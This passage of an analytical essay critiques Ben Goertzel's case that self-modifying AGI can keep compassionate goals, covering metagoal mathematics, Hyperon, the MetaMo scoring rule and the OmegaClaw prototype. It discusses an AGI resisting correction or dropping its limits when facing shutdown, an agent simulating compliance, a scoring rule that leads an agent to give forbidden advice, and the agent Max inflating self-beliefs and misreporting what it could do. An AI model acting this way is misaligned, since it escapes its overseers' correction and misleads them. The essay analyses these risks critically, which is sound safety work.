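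Schauder's theorem has weaker assumptions and a weaker conclusion. The process must be continuous, so that small differences beforehand make only small differences afterwards. It must also stay within a set that is convex, meaning that any blend of two members is also a member, and compact, roughly meaning that a finite number of members can come close to everything in the set. The theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point, but repeating the process may not lead there. For example, if you keep rotating a disc by a quarter turn, the centre stays where it is, but every other point circles it without getting any closer.

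An AGI relying on Schauder's theorem would therefore have to search for a stable state. Goertzel suggests that it could simulate or reason about possible changes to itself and reject those that led to instability or large drift. He expects this to suit the resource-rich minds he described in 2023.

He applies both theorems to probabilities. He describes an AGI over a stretch of time by how likely it is to be in each possible state, then asks how those probabilities change from one stretch to the next. This allows for random events. It also helps with continuity, because the probability of each decision can change smoothly even when a small difference tips the decision itself.

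Goertzel says he has only "roughly sketched" his proofs and hopes others will do more rigorous work. A contraction condition also appears in MetaMo, the motivational framework used in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026).

### How far the goals could drift

The paper has no numerical example, but a simple one shows how much depends on c. Suppose a distance of 1 separates wanting to help people from not caring about them, and the AGI's first change to its goals is 0.1. If each later change is at most c times the one before, the total drift is at most 0.1/(1−c). When c is 0.5, this limit is 0.2, and the AGI still cares about people. When c is 0.9, the limit is 1.0, so the AGI could obey the metagoal perfectly and still stop caring about people.

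Random events make this worse. Suppose they can add as much as 0.01 to each change. With c at 0.9, a change of 0.1 could be followed by another of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1. The changes could stay at that size forever, and if they all pointed the same way, their total would grow without limit. If they pointed in random directions, the AGI would typically still be about 1.0 away from its original goals after a hundred steps.

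Goertzel expects random events to keep nudging the goals, but he thinks the goals will only fluctuate slightly. He compares the AGI to a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that friction keeps from swinging too far, and says the metagoal acts as a kind of restoring force. The comparison is wrong because a spring pulls the weight back to a particular place, while the metagoal only compares each change with the one before. It works like friction, which slows the goals down without pulling them back to where they started. The goals could therefore still drift a long way, as a speck of dust floating in water can despite friction.

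He lists seven ways his argument could fail, including too much noise. The AGI might also put too little effort into the metagoal, or a rare, extreme event might change its goals drastically. The system might jump suddenly, or have several stable states and move between them.

The measure d might also leave out something important, so that the goals look stable while the AGI changes. This seems especially serious for compassion. "Help people get what they want" and "help people get what they ought to want" differ by only a couple of words, but an AGI with the second goal might override everyone's wishes. A good measure would have to count a shift from the first goal to the second as a big change, and nobody knows how to write one that does so reliably.

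Finally, the metagoal's influence might erode as the AGI's other changes work around it, which is the same problem Goertzel sees with unchangeable parts. His partial answer is to integrate the metagoal closely into the AGI's motives, its model of itself and its view of the world. This has an advantage over a guardrail, which the AGI has a reason to get round when it blocks something the AGI wants, because the metagoal is itself something the AGI wants. But the AGI also wants other things, and the metagoal will sometimes be in the way of those.

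### A gap in the argument

Goertzel's list omits a more basic problem. The metagoal compares one AGI's goals at different times, but the contraction mapping theorem requires two AGIs with different starting points to become more alike. Goertzel assumes without justification that because each AGI's changes shrink, the difference between the two AGIs must shrink too. This objection comes from checking his inference step by step, not from his critics.

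AGIs that satisfy the metagoal don't have to end up with the same goals. If a kind AGI and a cruel AGI never change their goals, both satisfy the metagoal perfectly and remain as different as they were at the start. The same can happen if their goals do change. If one starts at 0 and the other at 5, and each moves up by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, they will approach 0.2 and 5.2, staying 5 apart the whole time.

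Goertzel shouldn't want this step to work anyway. If every AGI approached the same end state, starting one off compassionate wouldn't affect where it ended up, and he admits he can't show that an AGI with bad values would improve. His overall case needs more than one stable end state, including a compassionate one that every sufficiently compassionate AGI will approach, yet he lists multiple stable states as a way for his argument to fail.

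Goertzel could do without the theorem, because if there is little noise, the first change is small and c is well below 1, adding up the changes shows that the AGI's goals will stay close to where they began. He could deal with noise by adding a metagoal that compares the AGI's current goals with its original ones and pulls them back if they have moved too far. But this would permanently tie the AGI to goals that people chose at the beginning, and he writes that superintelligences almost surely won't adhere slavishly to "human-era goals and motivations".

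Like the self-checks Goertzel proposed for resource-rich minds, the metagoal would preserve cruel goals just as well as kind ones. Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with almost any final goal have a reason to protect it, because a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. This is part of why he worries about superintelligence.

Goertzel's best reply is that the metagoal only has to preserve an AGI's goals, since its developers are supposed to have made it compassionate already. This is a good reply, but it requires the developers to get the first goals nearly right. If they make a mistake, an AGI strongly committed to keeping its goals may resist their attempts to fix it.

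Goertzel doesn't expect a real AGI to follow one metagoal rigidly. He suggests a mixture in which the AGI lets its goals evolve at a moderate pace when it can do so reliably, and keeps them stable when it can't. If it is failing badly at its goals, it leans toward changing them. If it can't see how to survive or grow under either metagoal, it could set both aside and try "more adventurous self-modification". He says this resembles the motivation of living creatures, which seems right. But an AGI that thought people were about to shut it down might decide its survival was at stake and abandon its limits on changing its goals when people most needed those limits.

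### Why the AGI would have to understand itself

An AGI that searches for safe changes to itself has to predict what each change would do. If it became too complicated to predict its own behaviour, the search would fail, and so would its attempt to control how its goals changed. Goertzel argues that it would therefore prefer changes that left it able to understand itself, and would simplify or reorganize itself when it was becoming too complicated. He concludes that an AGI that succeeded would come to understand itself very well as a side effect.

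He thinks this holds most strongly for metagoals that rely on a broad search of possible selves. Step-by-step metagoals, which are based on the contraction mapping theorem, give an AGI a weaker reason to understand itself, because comparing its present goals with its past ones takes less self-knowledge.

This is close to the converse of his third premise. His argument requires self-understanding to keep goals stable, but here he argues that trying to control how goals change will encourage self-understanding. The two could support each other, since an AGI that predicts itself better can reject more of the harmful changes. But an AGI with a reason to understand itself may still be unable to. Staying comprehensible could also put the AGI at a disadvantage, because it would sometimes have to turn down a more powerful design whose effects it couldn't predict, and a less careful rival might adopt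 that design and overtake it.

### The gap before superintelligence

Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that he had spent much of the previous year on the mathematics of self-modification. He had convinced himself that a beneficial superintelligence could, with high probability, keep its beneficial goals as it changed itself. But he hadn't found a way to prove this for a system that is "just barely human-level intelligent".

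Goertzel imagines altering his own hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, after simulating how the Earth would turn out with that change. A superintelligence might be able to do something like this well enough to learn whether a change would violate its goals, but an AGI at roughly the human level would have too little computing power and would find it harder to model itself.

The mathematics is also easier for very large systems. Goertzel compared this to genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions by selecting among many candidates and are easier to analyse as the population approaches infinity. He said MIRI had run into the same difficulty, because its elegant theory about agents with nearly infinite computing power didn't reveal much about systems barely big enough for general intelligence.

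An early AGI could still take precautions, such as reasoning as well as possible about each change beforehand, or trying the change on a copy of itself, as Goertzel's experimental agent OmegaClaw now does. But self-diagnosis has not helped much in at least one existing system. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) analyses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own code. Its score on a software repair test rose by an average of 0.33 percentage points per edit when it diagnosed its own failures and chose what to fix, and by 0.34 when its designers named the problem to fix. This is only weak evidence about AGI, because the agent is much less capable and the study measured coding skill rather than the stability of its goals.

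Goertzel told Shapira he is most worried about the period between the first AGI and superintelligence, which his mathematics doesn't cover. He expects progress to speed up in that period, as AGIs rewrite their own code and build new hardware. If an AGI gradually lost its compassion before it became a superintelligence, then by his argument the superintelligence would be good at keeping whatever goals were left.

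Shapira asked whether the first versions of AGI might stabilize on something horrible for humans. Goertzel answered that the bottleneck was the lack of a formal model of the human world. He would like researchers to build the best one they can and use it to study how early AGIs would change their goals. But he said that even much easier projects don't get enough resources. For example, his friend Josef Urban is trying to create an open formalization of all known mathematics and can't afford the server time.

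## Building it with Hyperon and a decentralized network

Goertzel's argument depends on an AGI being able to inspect its own workings well enough to predict the effects of changing them. His fourth premise is that OpenCog Hyperon, the open-source framework his team is building, is better suited to this kind of self-inspection than a language model is.

### The Atomspace and MeTTa

Hyperon stores its knowledge in the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links. A link can join any number of nodes, rather than just two as in an ordinary network, and can also point to another link. The system can therefore record statements about statements, such as "Anna doubts that the bridge is safe".

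*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes MeTTa, a programming language in which every program is part of the Atomspace, the same network that holds the system's knowledge. Programs run by rewriting pieces of that network. The name is short for Meta-Type-Talk, but Goertzel has noticed that *metta* is also a Buddhist term for loving-kindness. In one example, a programmer stores the facts that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot, then asks for everything that is a robot. The system can search its own code in the same way, reason about what it finds and change it. An AI written in Python can't normally do this, because its code isn't part of the knowledge it reasons about.

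Several methods of reasoning share this memory. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain premises. Evolutionary learning generates many programs and keeps the ones that work. Developers can also attach neural networks, including language models. Goertzel hopes that when one method gets stuck, the system will translate the problem into a form that another can handle.

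A language model stores its knowledge in billions of numbers, which researchers can only partly interpret and developers usually freeze after training. Goertzel told Shapira that language models are bad at remembering what has happened to them, and that companies add external memories to hack around the problem. A Hyperon agent, by contrast, can keep a record of what it did and why, and of how it changed its own code.

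This is a real advantage, but only for code written in MeTTa. Goertzel and colleagues warn that a program can't query a component written outside MeTTa as it would an ordinary MeTTa definition. Neural networks are among these components. Even when programmers can read every line of a large program, they can still fail to predict what it will do, and the Atomspace can be very large. By 2023 the team had tested a version with 300 million nodes and links.

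### Are language models creative?

Goertzel also told Shapira that language models are "derivative" and recombine their training data "in a shallow way". In 2023 he and his colleagues said these models would struggle to produce things such as groundbreaking mathematical theorems.

Goertzel has since conceded part of this, telling Shapira in the 2026 debate that language models can, if erratically, do mathematics and work out new physics theories.

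Goertzel thinks the key to using language models in mathematics is to combine them with other software, such as a proof checker, which supplies the grounding in reality that a model lacks. But a checker only establishes whether a proof works, so something else has to produce the proof. If the model does this by recombining its training data, then recombination isn't as shallow as he suggests.

Goertzel thinks companies aren't trying to make their models fundamentally creative, because they can automate much of the economy without that. He hopes evolutionary learning will make Hyperon agents more creative. But he doesn't offer results comparing them with the companies' models, and he told Shapira that what impresses him about his team's current prototype doesn't necessarily show up on benchmarks.

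### Writing care into the goals

Goertzel's 2023 plan for making Hyperon ethical used a language model, because he had found that these models were better than most people at predicting what a highly ethical person would do. A Hyperon system could have a "brain lobe", a language model trained to imitate human moral judgment, and consult it before acting. One of the system's top-level goals could be to act in ways the lobe rated as ethical. PLN would check the lobe's answers, because people might trick the lobe. Developers would also use early systems in fields like healthcare and education, and encourage them to develop values of their own close to "compassion, joy, growth and choice".

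In the same paper, Goertzel wrote that people behave badly mostly because they put themselves or their tribe first, rather than because they don't know what is right. An AGI could have the same problem. The lobe would give it knowledge of what people consider ethical without making it care, and its goal of getting a good rating would give it a reason to describe its plans in whatever way the lobe rated highest.

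*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, which Goertzel wrote with Anna Mikeda in 2026, describes an agent whose motives are represented explicitly. Its needs include competence, reducing uncertainty, nurturing, and legitimacy, which means staying within ethical and safety limits. The agent tries to keep each need within a target band, as a body regulates its temperature, rather than maximize any of them. Mikeda and Goertzel want to avoid a "pathological caretaker" that maximizes nurturing forever. This is a sensible answer to the fear of an AI that pursues one goal without limit. But the agent estimates its own needs, so it could conclude that it had cared for someone enough when that person would disagree.

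Above the ordinary goals are two "overgoals" from MetaMo, the motivational framework behind the design. Individuation favours staying the same and transcendence favours growth, which are the two drives in Weinbaum's theory of open-ended intelligence. Together they set α, the fraction of the way that the agent moves from its present motivational state to a new one at each step:

α = α₀(1 − individuation) + β₀ · transcendence.

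Suppose α₀ and β₀ are both 0.3. An agent with individuation at 0.9 and transcendence at 0.1 moves 6% of the way. If those two values are swapped, it moves 54% of the way.

Neither overgoal concerns other people. Caring is one of the ordinary goals, and designers choose how much it counts. Mikeda and Goertzel sketch a companion that guides people through meditation and has nurturing among its eight goals. They also sketch a research assistant that gives nurturing less weight and doesn't include it in its list of goals. An AI that designs better AI would presumably be more like the research assistant, so the design doesn't yet guarantee a place for compassion where it matters most to Goertzel's argument.

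The agent chooses what to do by giving each possible action a score:

Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (∏ⱼ Cᵢⱼ)^(1/pᵢ) · ∏ₖ(1 − Dᵢₖ).

Each C term measures how well the action serves goal i in one respect. The formula takes the geometric mean of the pᵢ C terms for that goal, so that doing well in one respect can't make up for a failure in another. The D terms are objections, and an objection of 1 reduces the goal's score to zero. The formula then weights each goal's score by wᵢ and adds up the results.

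Mikeda and Goertzel write that this gives strong objections "veto-like force", especially those about legitimacy or safety. But an objection only affects the score for the goal it belongs to. Suppose nurturing and legitimacy each have a weight of 0.5, and a distressed student asks for medical advice that the agent isn't allowed to give. Giving the advice scores 0.9 on nurturing, while a full objection cuts its legitimacy score to 0. Gently refusing and suggesting a doctor scores 0.4 on both goals.

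- Giving the advice: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45
- Refusing: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40

The agent gives the forbidden advice. Designers could fix this by multiplying the total by a safety factor that falls to zero when there is a full objection. One benefit of writing motives down is that anyone can find a mistake like this with a little arithmetic, whereas nobody can check a language model's motives that way.

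Mikeda and Goertzel report no experiments, and they haven't connected the scoring rule to MetaMo's contraction condition, which is supposed to keep motivation stable. They admit that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else, and they propose keeping its motives and actions open to audit. This would help if the numbers labelled "nurturing" governed the agent's behaviour. But some of the actions the agent considers may come from a language model, which could influence the agent in ways those numbers don't show.

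### OmegaClaw

Goertzel's team has a working prototype called OmegaClaw, though it is far from AGI. It is modelled on OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model in a loop so it can keep acting on a computer and the internet. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, implemented the same idea in MeTTa and gave the agent an Atomspace for its memory. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from the company Fetch.ai, puts the control loop at about 200 lines of code. If a user suggests that the agent rewrite its code to improve its memory, it can do so while the conversation continues.

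Goertzel told Shapira that the agent sometimes breaks its own code and disables itself. At other times it tries to do what the user wants, but misunderstands completely and does "the wrong dumb thing". To address the first problem, his team had the agent clone itself and try each change on the clone. This is a good precaution against changes that stop the agent from working, but it is less useful against changes that slightly alter the agent's goals, because the altered clone might run perfectly well.

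In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recounts how Hammer asked an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick to audit its beliefs about itself. Max recorded seven as honestly as it could and noticed nothing wrong, but a colleague named Kevin challenged it and found that some were inflated. (Max says in one place that five were, and in another that Kevin caught two.) Max later used this experience to criticize a paper on honesty that Goertzel had produced with several language models, arguing that an agent can't correct dishonesty it can't see, so it needs scheduled audits that compare its beliefs across contexts. Goertzel agreed and revised the mathematics. In the new version, no penalty for dishonesty is large enough to help if the audits expose none of the hidden contradictions.

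Goertzel was impressed that Max could apply abstract mathematics to its own behaviour. But Max needed an outsider to find its mistakes, which is a reason not to rely on self-understanding alone. In the same conversation, Max insisted that it couldn't open a Google Drive link, then opened it after Goertzel pressed. According to the post's subtitle, the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly", but when Goertzel asked a few days later, Max said it had built the audits but they weren't yet running in its continuous loop.

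OmegaClaw had no sophisticated goal system when Goertzel spoke to Shapira. He promised one "by the end of the summer", with compassion among its goals, and said experiments on alignment would begin in the autumn. It isn't clear whether OmegaClaw has that system yet. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* points developers to public code for MetaMo, but OmegaClaw may not use it. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a post from summer 2026, Goertzel says his team is moving control "step by step" from the language model to the Atomspace.

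In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel makes the bolder claim that OmegaClaw agents can "possess" a goal, meaning that an agent's memory and reasoning would regenerate the goal if someone deleted its explicit statement. This would make compassion harder to lose, but it would also make a mistaken goal harder to remove.

The summer post also proposes using groups of these agents to build their own successors. They would add one mechanism at a time from the research literature, compare the result with the previous version, and keep the mechanism only if it helped. This requires a broad set of tests, which the team didn't yet have. In one planned test environment, a "boring deterministic policy engine" would decide what the agents may do, and nothing they said could get them new permissions. Goertzel thinks this kind of fixed constraint won't contain an AGI, though he can reasonably expect it to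 contain agents this limited. His list of what would count as real progress includes faster learning and intact permission boundaries, but not evidence that the system cares about people.

### Many owners or a few

Goertzel wants to run AGI on a network with no central owner. He has favoured decentralization for decades, and in 1995 he announced on a web page that he would one day run for US president on a "decentralizationist" platform. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he argued that an AGI is less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of people with different interests help to build and govern it. He added that openness makes AGI technically safer, for reasons similar to why open-source software is often safer than closed software.

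His argument is mostly about the period between the first AGI and superintelligence, which he considers the most dangerous. He expects AGI to become far more capable within about six to twelve months, and says it could happen faster if the AGI weren't cautious about changing itself. Meanwhile, people will still be trying to use AGIs for their own ends. He fears a race between an American AGI and a Chinese AGI, with each having to modify itself faster than the other. He also worries that automation will destroy jobs in countries that can't afford a basic income, leading to terrorism and fascist crackdowns, and that an AGI developing in such a world would be more likely to turn out badly.

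Goertzel told Shapira that the realistic choice in this period is either many groups around the world having their own AGIs or Trump, Xi and Putin having one each. He would like a rational, democratic world government to set the pace, but he doesn't expect one in time. If those are the options, his preference for many groups is understandable. But a decentralized network wouldn't stop governments from building their own AGIs, and they could use his open code to do it. More groups could also mean more racing, since many AGIs might feel forced to improve themselves recklessly to keep up with each other, just as two might.

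Shapira asked how the balance would work if many independent groups had access to superhuman AI. Goertzel replied that superintelligences would form a "mindplex", a word Yudkowsky coined for him to describe something between a mind and a society. AIs could exchange parts of their minds instead of only words, so they could understand one another and coordinate far better than people do, though he concedes that this wouldn't make selfish AIs kind.

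The mindplex therefore addresses the world after superintelligence, while Goertzel thinks the danger is greatest before it. When Shapira asked whether one of the independent AIs might go rogue and leave the others to keep it in check, Goertzel said this was more likely in the earlier period, but he didn't explain how the others would stop it. More AIs on the good side wouldn't necessarily be enough, because a single group that released a dangerous virus could do enormous harm before anyone else had a vaccine.

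The comparison with open-source software has a related weakness. When someone finds a bug in Linux, everyone can install the correction. But if someone removes the compassion from a copy of an open AGI, other people can't correct that copy without its owner's cooperation. Goertzel has made the same point about the safety conditioning of language models. Removing compassion might be even easier in a system like Mikeda and Goertzel's, where somebody could set the weight on nurturing to zero. If goals do grow back, this might not work on a mature agent, but anyone could use the open code to build a new one without nurturing.

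In the summer post, Goertzel imagines many groups of OmegaClaw agents sharing what they learn. The people running each group would build in their own idea of good values, and the network's values would be a changing blend of these. He thinks this is roughly as it should be. But the blend would represent the people who chose to run agents, and those with the most computers would presumably count for more, so the network would be compassionate only if most of the people running agents were.

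### The network and Goertzel's stake in it

Much of this network is still a plan. SingularityNET joined with other blockchain projects to form the ASI Alliance, and they merged their tokens into one, ASI, in 2024. The alliance, which Goertzel also heads, has released a version of Hyperon that he calls extremely fast and scalable, though he says there is still work to do. Agents can already run on SingularityNET's existing platform. ASI Chain, a blockchain designed to run Hyperon programs, was still at the developer stage in summer 2026, with a public test version due before the full launch. Goertzel had told Shapira to expect that launch around the end of the year.

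He also told Shapira about OpenBGI (BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence"), a new project with a commercial company and a non-profit. He wants agreements between them that would stop the company from pushing the non-profit aside once they have AGI, and says OpenAI should have been set up this way. By the summer he was writing about spinning out a venture called BGI Labs, which would sell products based on the agents.

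The network doesn't yet have the broad participation that Goertzel's safety argument assumes. In 2023 he admitted that OpenCog had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of developers, and he and his colleagues wrote that a small group had built most of Hyperon in "a somewhat insular manner". They planned to change this once they had a version that outsiders could use.

Goertzel also has a financial interest in decentralization. SingularityNET set aside tokens in 2017 to pay developers, and on the day of the debate all ASI tokens together were worth $541 million. He expects subscriptions to AI systems on ASI Chain to increase demand for the tokens, because the network would convert customers' dollars into tokens behind the scenes. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that grand promises about AGI keep attracting investment partly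 because they concern a future too distant and vague for anyone to check. Goertzel does give a date for human-level AGI, 2029. He also joked to Shapira that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI". These points don't make his arguments wrong, but they are a reason to want evidence from people who don't hold the tokens.

Goertzel also has a stake in reaching AGI first. When Shapira asked whether he would speed up or slow down everyone's AI research if he could, Goertzel said he would speed it up, because he thinks he can reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway. If he is right, a small team will choose the first AGI's goals, even if many people own the computers it runs on.
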